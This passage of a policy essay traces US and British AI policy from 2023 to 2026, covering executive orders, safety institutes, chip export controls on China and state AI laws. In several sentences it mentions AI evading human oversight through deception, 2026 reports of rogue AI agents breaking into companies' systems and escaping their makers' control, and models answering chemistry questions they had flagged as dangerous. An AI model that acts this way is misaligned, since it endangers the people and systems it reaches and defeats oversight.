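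The American government went further on 30 October 2023, when President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* (2023). The order opened with AI's potential for both "promise and peril". The perils it listed were fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but not extinction.

The closest echo of the extinction warning was in the definition of a "dual-use foundation model" in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Covington's *Biden Administration Releases Artificial Intelligence Executive Order* (2023), a law firm's summary, describes this as a broadly capable model with at least tens of billions of parameters. The model also had to perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose "a serious risk to security", the economy or public health. The order's first two examples of such tasks were helping non-experts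 make weapons of mass destruction and carrying out powerful cyberattacks. The third, an idea from the literature on superintelligence, was the "evasion of human control or oversight" through deception.

According to a chart by the law firm Brownstein, the Commerce Department had 90 days to make companies report to the government on any model they were developing, or intended to develop, that met this definition. The companies had to describe how they protected the model from theft and give the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make it do something dangerous. Until the department set its own threshold, the requirement applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, several times as much computing as outside experts thought GPT-4 had needed.

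This was only a duty to report, so a company whose model failed every test could still release it after telling the government the results. Covington also noted some ambiguity about how officials would decide which models the definition covered.

It is hard to know how much the philosophers and their donors influenced the order. Matheny said RAND had played a part in it, but many other groups also advised the White House. Biden's deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told a reporter that the president had also become more worried after watching a *Mission: Impossible* film whose villain is a rogue AI.

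### Bletchley Park

Two days after Biden signed the order, Sunak opened a summit at Bletchley Park. The governments there agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They also mentioned "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent", meaning that an AI might not do what its makers want.

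The declaration does not contain the words "extinction" or "existential", and it imposes no duties. The governments promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety and to meet again in 2024. They agreed that developers of unusually powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" to make them safe, but only encouraged them to be open about their plans for doing so. Each country remained free to make rules suited to its own circumstances.

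Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Comment on the Bletchley Declaration*, welcomed an international consensus that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm. He works at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which had spent years trying to build such a consensus. ITPro's *Bletchley Declaration draws cautious approval* reported that others were more cautious and wanted more specific commitments. Both reactions seem fair. Getting China and the United States to sign the same warning was an achievement, but vague wording made it easier, and neither country had to change anything afterwards.

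The summit's more lasting results were institutions. Britain turned its taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and the United States announced an institute of the same name within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. Neither could block a model's release, and both depended on companies for access to models. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the American institute access to major new models before and after release. But the agreements didn't require anyone to publish the test results, and they didn't cover all the leading companies, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out.

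The governments at Bletchley also asked Bengio to lead a scientific review of the risks, which became the International AI Safety Report. Its first full edition, by about 100 experts, came out in January 2025. Some of the experts thought loss of control was implausible, some thought it likely, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention. The report was less dramatic than the one-sentence statement of 2023, and probably described expert opinion more accurately. A second edition followed in February 2026.

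### From safety to security

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting requirement had been in force for about a year. The Commerce Department had proposed a permanent rule requiring regular reports but hadn't finished it.

The institutes survived under new names. In February 2025, three days after US Vice-President JD Vance criticised excessive caution about AI at a summit in Paris, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. It said the institute would focus on serious risks such as cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and not on bias or freedom of speech. But the institute kept much of the work that people who fear extinction cared about. Its researchers went on studying whether people could lose control of AI, and that July it announced a £15 million fund for research on alignment,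 which means getting AI to do what people intend.

The American change was sharper. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) announced in June that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Lutnick complained that national security had for too long been used to excuse "censorship and regulations". The centre would make voluntary agreements with companies and test for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". It would also assess rival countries' AI, check it for back doors, and defend American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad.

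Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute About Priorities Not Semantics*, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards innovation, speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, writing for an advocacy group that supports AI safeguards, described the change as "the continuation of the Institute’s core mission under a new name". Both were partly right. The centre still had to test models for their most dangerous abilities. But "demonstrable" is a difficult standard to meet for loss of control, because the main worry is about systems more capable than any that people can now test. And an agency that has to help companies resist foreign rules may find it awkward to publish evidence for those rules.

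A year later the Trump administration brought back part of what it had revoked. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directed agencies to develop a secret test of models' hacking abilities and to ask companies for access before release. According to the Congressional Research Service, participating companies give the government 30 days to examine a model before other trusted partners, such as power companies, receive it. Some of the order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, but companies can choose whether to take part. The service warns that the scheme will leave gaps if major developers stay out, if officials define the covered models too narrowly, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the problems. It also describes a shift in focus from safety, such as making AI share human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks.

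*US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House finished the testing framework in August, weeks after rogue AI agents had broken into companies' systems. In September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the government still hadn't published it.

Even with voluntary rules, the administration has sometimes restricted what companies can offer. According to the Congressional Research Service, it required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced hacking abilities. Biden's reporting requirement had never stopped anyone from offering a model. Direct intervention is also harder for companies to plan for than a published rule, because they can only guess when officials will next step in.

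In April 2026 the US government hired a director for the American centre and fired him within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months*). By October the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), and the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*.

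The Associated Press reported in November, in *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, that the centre still had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. Some critics feared the White House would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others thought being closer to the president might bring the centre more attention and money.

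Some testing continues. In October Scale AI released DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions developed with the centre. The questions concern knowledge that someone could use for good or harm, such as how to synthesise a protein. Scale tested roughly 30 leading models, which got about half the questions right on average, while the best got about 67%. More worryingly, the models usually answered even when they had identified a question as potentially dangerous, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*. This is useful work on a real danger, but that danger is very different from the AI takeover Bostrom described.

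Bostrom's term "superintelligence" has lasted better than his argument. The US government now uses "super intelligence" as its term for AI of every kind, although some experts find it more aspirational than accurate (Terrill, 2026, *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*). The official term can therefore cover routine software, such as a program that sorts an army's spare parts, as well as what *Superintelligence* described, which might end human control of the future.

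President Trump made a series of policy changes after an Anthropic engineer resigned in September 2026 with a warning about the dangers of AI, the Associated Press reports. He asked companies for "tremendous self-policing", commissioned a report on the risks and set up a Super Intelligence Force, which he said was meant to keep America dominant in AI. The resignation may not have prompted these changes, because reports of AI agents escaping their makers' control had alarmed the public at about the same time.

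### Did extinction crowd out everything else?

Critics of the 2023 campaign thought it distracted officials from people AI was already hurting. Some of the first to object were Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and their co-authors, whose well-known paper on the harms of large language models was cited in the pause letter's notes alongside Bostrom's book. They replied within days that the real dangers came from companies, which were exploiting workers, taking people's data and filling the internet with false text. In their view, talk of powerful "digital minds" made those companies' choices harder to see.

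Before the Bletchley summit, more than 100 organisations and individuals, including Britain's Trades Union Congress, told Sunak in an open letter that he had left out the workers and communities most affected by AI. The summit's declaration partly supports their criticism. The governments affirmed the "necessity and urgency" of dealing with bias, privacy and fairness, but they described only the risks of frontier AI as "especially urgent", and nearly all the follow-up work they promised concerned frontier AI.

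Kamala Harris, then the US vice-president, replied to this criticism in a speech in London on the first day of the summit. She asked whether it wasn't existential for an old man to lose his health insurance because of a faulty algorithm, and she wanted governments to deal with the whole range of harms. Hendrycks had similarly argued, when he released the extinction statement, that societies can manage several risks at once. In October 2023 the Future of Life Institute joined the youth group Encode Justice in a letter asking for American policies on both present harms and future threats.

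Societies can in principle address both extinction risk and AI's present harms, but ministers have limited time and institutes have limited staff. Researchers can test with experiments whether extinction warnings distract the public from present harms. For governments, the official record is a better guide, and the American record doesn't fit the claim of distraction very well. Biden's executive order on AI mentioned discrimination, fraud and workers in its first paragraph and gave agencies instructions on civil rights, consumers and jobs. When Trump revoked the order, he ended those instructions along with the reporting duty for powerful models.

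Later events fit the criticism better, though not quite as the critics expected. Britain dropped bias from its institute's focus but kept dangerous capabilities. Lutnick's statement still covered hacking, biology and chemistry, but not discrimination. Extinction warnings may have contributed by making catastrophic risk respectable enough to remain a policy concern after a change of government. But Lutnick blamed "censorship and regulations" for the change, complaints that had little to do with extinction.

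Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute in New York, now makes the same objection about national security. He told the Associated Press that the administration treats model safety as a security matter that requires secrecy and executive discretion, and that this overshadows risks to privacy, consumers and civil rights. The hacking incidents of 2026 give governments good reason to worry about security, and publishing some details of the tests would help attackers. But secrecy is also a problem for people who fear extinction, because they can't check test results that the government doesn't publish.

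## How did the control claim shape US policy on chips and public investment?

The control claim led the US government to restrict what Nvidia could sell to China, while warnings of extinction mostly led it to ask AI companies for information and test results. But officials seldom stated the control claim as bluntly as Putin had, and the reasons they gave for a measure often didn't match what it did.

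An early example is the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018. Eric Schmidt chaired it, and its 15 members included Jason Matheny and executives from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle. In their March 2021 final report, they warned that America was "not prepared to defend or compete in the AI era" and that China could overtake it in AI within a decade. They wanted the government to double its spending on non-military AI research every year until it reached $32 billion in 2026, and to keep America at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips.

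The commissioners feared that America would lose the military and economic advantages it was used to. They didn't claim that the leader in AI would rule the world, so their view is a weaker version of premise 4 and much easier to believe. Some of their employers stood to earn a lot from the spending.

### As large a lead as possible

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told a summit held by the commission in July 2021 that long-term American leadership in technology was "not assured" (White House, 2021). Fourteen months later, he set a more ambitious goal than the commission's. He said the United States had previously tried to stay only "a couple of generations ahead" of its competitors in certain key technologies, but in foundational ones such as advanced chips it now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor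 Jake Sullivan*).

Sullivan's speech treated AI as one item under computing, which he expected to matter most over the coming decade, along with biotechnology and clean energy. But unlike staying two generations ahead, the new goal had no natural stopping point, because a country can always try to enlarge its lead. Sullivan also drew a lesson from that year's sanctions on Russia, which he said had forced it to use chips from dishwashers in its military equipment. He concluded that export controls could wear down an adversary as well as deny it technology.

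Three weeks later, on 7 October 2022, the Commerce Department imposed the controls. Exporters needed a licence to send China advanced computing chips, computers containing them or chipmaking equipment, according to *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a later update by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce agency that runs the controls. The official reason was to stop China from using these products to modernise its armed forces, according to Mondaq's law-firm summary *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*.

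The controls went well beyond the official reason for them, applying to every Chinese buyer, including companies that wanted the chips to recommend videos or answer customers' questions. Officials could defend this by arguing that nobody can tell how a chip will be used once it reaches China. But in practice the controls were holding back the whole Chinese AI industry, which fits Sullivan's speech better than it fits the official reason.

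Sullivan later told the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the Biden administration's approach was to "compete like hell" while managing the competition through intensive diplomacy. He thought this could work even with very powerful AI, and he didn't think the rivalry had to end in victory.

### How a chip control is meant to preserve a lead

Training a leading model takes tens of thousands of specialised chips running together for weeks or months. Nvidia designs most of them, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from a few Dutch, Japanese and American firms. Nearly every stage uses American technology, so the US government claims authority even over chips made in Taiwan. Its export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the best chips and Chinese factories from buying the machines they would need to make their own.

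A fixed limit on the speed of chips sold to China becomes stricter every year as the best chips improve. Suppose the best chip doubles in speed every two years, while the fastest chip China can get stays the same. After six years, a Chinese company would need eight times as many chips to match an American data centre, along with more electricity and more engineers to make the chips work together.

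Chip controls have a smaller effect on AI itself. Halving China's computing power would add a little over three months to the American lead, based on the Institute for Progress's estimate of what extra computing power is worth. The controls also don't stop Chinese companies from distilling American models.

Officials have to keep rewriting the rules. The 2022 limit depended partly on how fast chips could exchange data, so Nvidia made versions for China with slower connections. A year later the Bureau of Industry and Security switched to a measure based on how much processing power a chip packs into a given area, and extended the licence requirement to more than 40 countries to stop buyers from sending chips on to China. In December 2024, the bureau's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) extended the controls to more chipmaking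 equipment and to the fast memory that AI chips need.

In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones at a much lower cost. Phenomenal World's *Great Power Antinomies* (2025) describes the result as a catch-22 for supporters of US export controls on chips. If DeepSeek had managed without restricted American chips, the controls hadn't held it back. If it had bought them through intermediaries in Singapore, as a House committee concluded, the controls hadn't worked.

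But export controls can slow a company down without stopping it. DeepSeek said it trained the model underlying R1 on one of the slower chips Nvidia made for China, which had been legal to sell there until October 2023. Its founder had also said that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money.

### Rationing chips to friends

In October 2024 Biden signed a National Security Memorandum on AI. Its stated aims were for America to lead the development of safe AI, use AI for national security and shape international rules. Biden told agencies to speed up permits for data centres and power supplies, make it easier for skilled foreigners to come, and treat spying on American AI companies as an intelligence priority. He also asked the AI Safety Institute to test the most capable models. An accompanying framework barred agencies from using AI to remove people from decisions about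 launching nuclear weapons. The memorandum therefore drew on both the control claim and the warnings about safety.

The "diffusion rule" came closest of any US measure to treating advanced AI as a source of power over everyone. The Commerce Department issued it on 13 January 2025, a week before Biden left office. Its stated purpose was to keep advanced AI away from malicious actors while letting trustworthy countries have it, according to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a summary by the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg.

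The rule divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies could buy chips fairly freely. China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. All other countries, including Poland, Switzerland and India, faced national limits on chip imports, although companies that met strict security conditions could get more. The department also required licences for exporting the weights of the most capable closed models. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes these arrangements in more detail.

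Swiss banks were unlikely to be the malicious actors the department was worried about. Two guests on ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* gave better explanations. Jimmy Goodrich, a consultant to RAND, said officials wanted the largest data centres to stay in the United States. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst, said Chinese companies were getting round the controls by renting chips abroad. Malaysia had added about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity in a few years, as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and much of it was for the Chinese company ByteDance and others.

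Companies that sold chips and data centres objected strongly to the export controls. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, argues that talk of an arms race with China has won AI companies subsidies and public support. But it calls the argument a "double-edged sword", because the resulting export controls closed a huge market to Nvidia and Oracle. Their loss of that market counts against the view that the race argument is only a cover for corporate interests.

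In May 2025, just before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. It formally revoked the rule in November 2026.

### A Manhattan Project without the bomb

The control claim also became a reason to spend public money. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 provided $52 billion for making and researching semiconductors in America. Sullivan pointed out that this was more than the Manhattan Project had cost, adjusted for inflation. Congress had other motives, including pandemic shortages and the hope of factory jobs. According to Phenomenal World, Biden used rivalry with China to win support for expensive industrial policy after much of his social programme had failed in Congress.

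In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan group that advises Congress, asked Congress in its first recommendation to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project. The goal would be "racing to and acquiring" AGI, which the commission defined as AI that matches or exceeds people in every cognitive domain. The government would sign long contracts with AI and data-centre companies and give them priority for supplies. Aschenbrenner had argued for a state project five months earlier.

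The commissioners had much better evidence that China wanted to lead in AI than that it was racing to build AGI. A company could also support their plan for the contracts it offered, without believing that AGI was near. Congress hasn't created the programme they proposed.

The Trump administration opened its July 2025 AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, with the control claim. *Winning the Race* says that whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will "set global AI standards" and gain economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race. America won that race but did not gain the control over the earth that Lyndon Johnson had promised.

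The plan included faster permits for data centres, stronger enforcement of chip controls and pressure on states not to regulate AI too heavily. It also proposed exporting American chips, models and software to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. Six months earlier, Biden's officials had rationed chips to some of the same countries, also to keep America ahead.

Trump revived the comparison with the Manhattan Project in Executive Order 14363 (November 2025), which launched the Genesis Mission. He wrote that America was in a race for global technology dominance and that the mission was comparable in urgency and ambition to the wartime project. He directed the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers and scientific data, train models on them, and use AI agents to help with research in areas such as fusion and new materials, but he did not order anyone to build AGI.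 The plan is closer to what Jeffrey Ding recommends, spreading a technology through the economy, than to a race for one decisive machine. The order itself provided no money, so the mission depends on what Congress approves.

Two months later, the White House published *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence*, a paper by the president's Council of Economic Advisers. Historians use "Great Divergence" to mean the period when industrial countries' incomes pulled far ahead of everyone else's. The council asked whether AI would cause a second one if it proved as transformative as the Industrial Revolution. It acknowledged that nobody knows, concentrated on current data about investment, performance and adoption, and ended by describing what Trump was doing to keep America in the lead.

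The comparison with the first divergence supports only part of the control claim, since that divergence didn't keep Britain ahead of Germany and the United States. A second divergence could leave both the United States and China far ahead of everyone else, with neither able to control the other.

### Where China gets its computing power

Before 2022 Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. Since then many have rented them abroad or smuggled them in. The Institute for Progress estimates that chips rented in other countries supply 24% of China's AI computing power and smuggled Nvidia chips another 22%, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*.

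Nobody can count smuggled chips directly, so the 22% could be far off. There is now little dispute that some smuggling happens. According to Representative Gregory Meeks, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a closed session of two House committees in early December 2026 that some American AI chips had been diverted to China, which Huang had previously denied. Meeks added that Huang hadn't specifically said the chips were Nvidia's (WXXI News, *Lawmakers describe 'willful blindness' by Nvidia's Huang about national security*, 2026).

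Some routes around US chip controls are surprisingly open. According to Korea JoongAng Daily, CBS News and a research group found that a company in Shenzhen owned one of Nvidia's preferred partners. The partner had agreed to lease 300 servers with Nvidia's latest chips to what CBS called a small whisky importer in Taiwan.

Renting computing power was a bigger gap in the rules because it appeared to be legal. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that the Bureau of Industry and Security had advised that selling computing power as a service wasn't an export, since nothing was shipped to the customer. On 16 November 2026 the bureau changed its position. Anyone supplying chips to a data centre abroad now needs a licence if the centre will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips provide,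 according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need licences, with exceptions for some American companies.

The new rule quickly disrupted some companies' plans. Moonshot gave up a $150 million lease on a data centre in Indonesia. Korea JoongAng Daily reports that Zhipu's next model, due in November, might not appear until 2027. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors that the rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*.

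The Institute for Progress's figures imply that China would fall about six weeks further behind if it lost all the computing power it rents abroad and replaced none of it, though the size of the setback is hard to estimate. Losing its smuggled chips too would increase the extra lag to about three months. Companies that rely heavily on rented chips would suffer more than those with their own data centres.

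China is also replacing American chips with its own. Nvidia once had about 95% of China's market for advanced chips. The research firm TrendForce expects Chinese suppliers, led by Huawei and Cambricon, to take nearly 80% of the country's AI server market in 2026, and foreign suppliers' share to fall from 34% to 21% in a year. These figures come from The Korea Times' *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit* (2026).

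These figures are weaker evidence of independence than they look. Huawei can gain customers even with worse chips because governments keep its rival out. TrendForce's figures also cover only servers in China, so they leave out the American chips that Chinese companies use in Malaysia. In *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Chinese analysts were confident about running finished models on domestic chips. But one of them, Xiang Ligang, acknowledged that China still lacks the most advanced lithography machines, which print the patterns on chips, and that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last for some time.

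### From denial to dependence

The Trump administration loosened some controls while tightening others. Nvidia had designed the H20 chip to comply with Biden's rules. It was much slower than Nvidia's best chips at training models but good at running them. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July, after Nvidia's CEO, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person.

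The rival theory behind the reversal was that China should depend on American technology. Huang argued that if Chinese companies couldn't buy from Nvidia, they would buy from Huawei, which would use the money to improve its chips and eventually compete with Nvidia everywhere. If they could buy from Nvidia, their engineers would keep writing software for its chips and find it expensive to switch. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CNBC that America should sell the Chinese enough for their developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack".

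Security experts and former officials from Trump's first term wrote to Lutnick that the decision was a "strategic misstep". His remark also hurt the policy in China, where people remember the opium that Britain forced the country to import in the nineteenth century. According to Phenomenal World, Chinese officials were so angry that they told companies not to buy the H20, and regulators soon extended the ban to Nvidia's other chips.

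In December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales to China of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials hoped the sales would slow China's efforts to make its own chips while they withheld Nvidia's newer designs, Blackwell and Rubin. The government would also collect a 25% duty on each chip as it passed through the United States.

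The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* set out the details in January 2026. Officials would consider each licence application on its merits instead of normally refusing it. Exporters had to show that the sale wouldn't delay any American order, that an independent American laboratory would test the chips, and that the buyer would keep unauthorised users out. China could receive at most half as many of each chip as American customers had.

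The bureau justified all this by citing "the need to maintain the United States' technological superiority". Biden's officials had refused to sell such chips for essentially the same reason. So people who accept the control claim can still disagree about whether to sell China a chip, depending on whether they think China would become independent faster with American chips or without them.

The evidence for the dependence theory is mixed. Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips enough to go to great trouble to rent and smuggle them. But Beijing discouraged purchases even when Washington allowed them, so it seems determined to build up its own suppliers. Dependence would also give America power over China mainly through the threat to cut off supplies, which is one of China's best reasons to avoid becoming dependent.

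Whether to sell chips to China also depends heavily on premise 1. If transformative AI is two years away, selling chips now would strengthen China in the period that matters most, and a weaker Huawei in the 2030s would do little to offset that. If it is 20 years away, Huawei's progress matters much more. Amodei and Huang each take the position that suits his company. Amodei, who expects powerful AI soon, opposes the sales. Huang told senators in *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026) that "America must win the global AI competition", but he argued that it would do so by having the world build its AI on American technology.

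### Sales stop from both sides

By May 2026 the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 Nvidia H200 chips each, but Nvidia hadn't delivered any, according to Khaleej Times' *US clears Nvidia's H200 chip sales to 10 China firms* (2026). The buyers had pulled back after guidance from Beijing. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that one worry was that the chips might contain hidden vulnerabilities, because they had to pass through the United States for Washington to collect its 25% cut.

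Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of H200s and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At that rate, annual sales would be less than a fifth of the $50 billion at which Huang had valued China's AI market. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter mainland China, according to a Reuters report carried by Financial Express (*Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China despite $2.4 billion in sales*, 2026).

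On 17 November, the day after the new rule on renting, Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping these chips to China. It gave no reason. Huang had resigned five days earlier over reports of affairs, including one with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for possible chip smuggling. The board reinstated him on 23 November, after Trump had lobbied for his return. In his statement to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, Huang said he believed Nvidia had never sold restricted chips to a customer it thought would divert them to China.

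Most of the pressure in Washington is now for tighter controls. Trump's economic adviser Kevin Hassett said in late November that the government would tighten them if it confirmed that some of the most advanced chips had reached China, Global Times reported. Both parties attacked Nvidia at the Senate Banking Committee hearing. The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, also wanted to know "why our government let him do that", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

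Trump still expects to sell China better chips eventually. In November he suggested that China could have Nvidia's Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. That would return the US to staying a couple of generations ahead, the policy that Sullivan abandoned in 2022.

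## Has the race argument been used to stop regulation?

American politicians and companies have used the race argument to oppose rules for their own AI industry, as well as to oppose selling chips to China's. They argue that American rules would slow down American companies but not Chinese ones. But people who oppose regulation usually have other reasons too, such as its cost or distrust of the officials who would enforce it, so the fact that an opponent mentioned China doesn't show that the race argument was decisive.

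### A veto in California and a speech in Paris

In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator in California, introduced SB 1047, a bill to regulate AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued a developer that broke the rules and caused serious harm.

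Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, wrote to Wiener that August that the federal government should regulate the most capable models because AI mattered so much for American competitiveness and national security. He also warned that engineers would leave California. Other opponents said less about rival countries. Developers of open-weight models feared being held responsible for what others did with modified copies. Companies with the same Chinese competitors disagreed about the bill. Anthropic concluded that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks, and Elon Musk said California should probably pass it.

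Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill singled out large, expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he didn't mention China. Opponents of the bill used the race argument in their campaign, but there is little sign that it was decisive.

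Vice-President JD Vance put the argument more forcefully at the Paris summit on 11 February 2025. He said that the AI future would not "be won by hand-wringing about safety" and that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He criticised Europe's rules on online platforms and privacy, and warned other governments against cheap technology from authoritarian regimes, clearly meaning China. He also suggested that big companies may ask for safety rules to protect themselves from smaller competitors.

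Only a summit statement with no legal force was directly at stake that day. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, while China and about 60 others did. But Vance had told allies that America would treat their rules as an obstacle, and his suspicion of companies that ask for regulation became important again in 2026.

### Overriding the states

The United States has no broad federal law on AI, so states have written their own. In 2025 state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills and enacted 131, according to the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group that wants one national standard. House Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. Senator Ted Cruz, its main supporter in the Senate, presented it as a way to beat China.

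The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July 2025 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). So nearly every Republican senator who wanted America to win the race voted against a measure that supporters said would help. Some cared more about protecting children online or about their states' right to make laws.

Trump tried again that November, warning in a post that without a single federal standard China would "easily catch us in the AI race". On 11 December he signed Executive Order 14365, in which he described a race with adversaries for supremacy and complained state rules got in the way. He told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and barred states with "onerous" laws from part of a federal broadband fund.

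A president can't repeal a state law by executive order, as Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, objected within days. But a lawsuit or a threat to funding can make legislators reconsider. Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, and the Justice Department and Musk's company xAI sued over it. Before any court ruled, the state replaced it with a weaker law based on notices to consumers, which EPIC said removed "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Colorado's governor and legislators had been uneasy about the original law for two years, so the lawsuits may only have sped up the change.

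The White House also opposed a bill from its own party. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House of Representatives, proposed requiring the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. A House committee approved his bill unanimously. In February 2026, the White House wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill died in the Senate. Fiefia still beat a sitting state senator in a June primary, by 69.5% to 30.5%, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

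States passed rules anyway. In August 2025, Illinois banned companies from offering therapy by AI, a month after the Senate rejected a moratorium that would probably have blocked such a law. On 29 September, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law, the RAISE Act, that December, days after Trump's order. In 2026 Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law although CCIA had asked for a veto.

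SB 53 is much milder than SB 1047. It does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down. Opponents of SB 1047 failed to stop SB 53, but they had already helped weaken what California would require of developers. California went further in September 2026, when Newsom signed laws setting up systems to certify independent AI evaluators and register AI auditors.

### The order that Trump called off

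The clearest case of the race argument stopping a rule involved a voluntary one. In April 2026 Anthropic limited the release of a model called Mythos Preview because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. This alarmed the Trump administration, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped call an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. Officials then drafted an executive order inviting AI companies to give the government their most capable models up to 90 days before release.

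Trump was due to sign an order to rein in AI on 21 May, but he called it off when some executives were already on their way to the ceremony. He told reporters that America was leading China and everybody else, and that he didn't want to do "anything that's going to get in the way of that lead". Two days earlier, Vance had said that the president wanted to win the AI race and also protect people (Binkley and O'Brien, 2026, *Trump says he’s calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*).

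David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had called him that morning to warn that the order would hurt America in its race with China, according to reports summarised in Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?* The Washington Post reported that Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had called too. Musk and Meta denied this, saying the conversations took place only after Trump had decided.

Sacks's more detailed objections had little to do with China. Mint's *Musk, Zuckerberg and Sacks called Trump*, which draws on the Post, describes three of them, along with officials' replies:

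- Companies would feel obliged to take part, even though the order was voluntary. Officials pointed out that the draft expressly ruled out compulsory licensing.
- Reviews would delay small updates to existing models. Officials said the order covered only frontier models.
- A later president could use the system more harshly. Officials replied that a later president wouldn't be bound by this order anyway.

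The last reply is right about the law, but a future president who wanted compulsory reviews would find them easier to introduce if there were already trained staff, a secret test and companies used to submitting their models.

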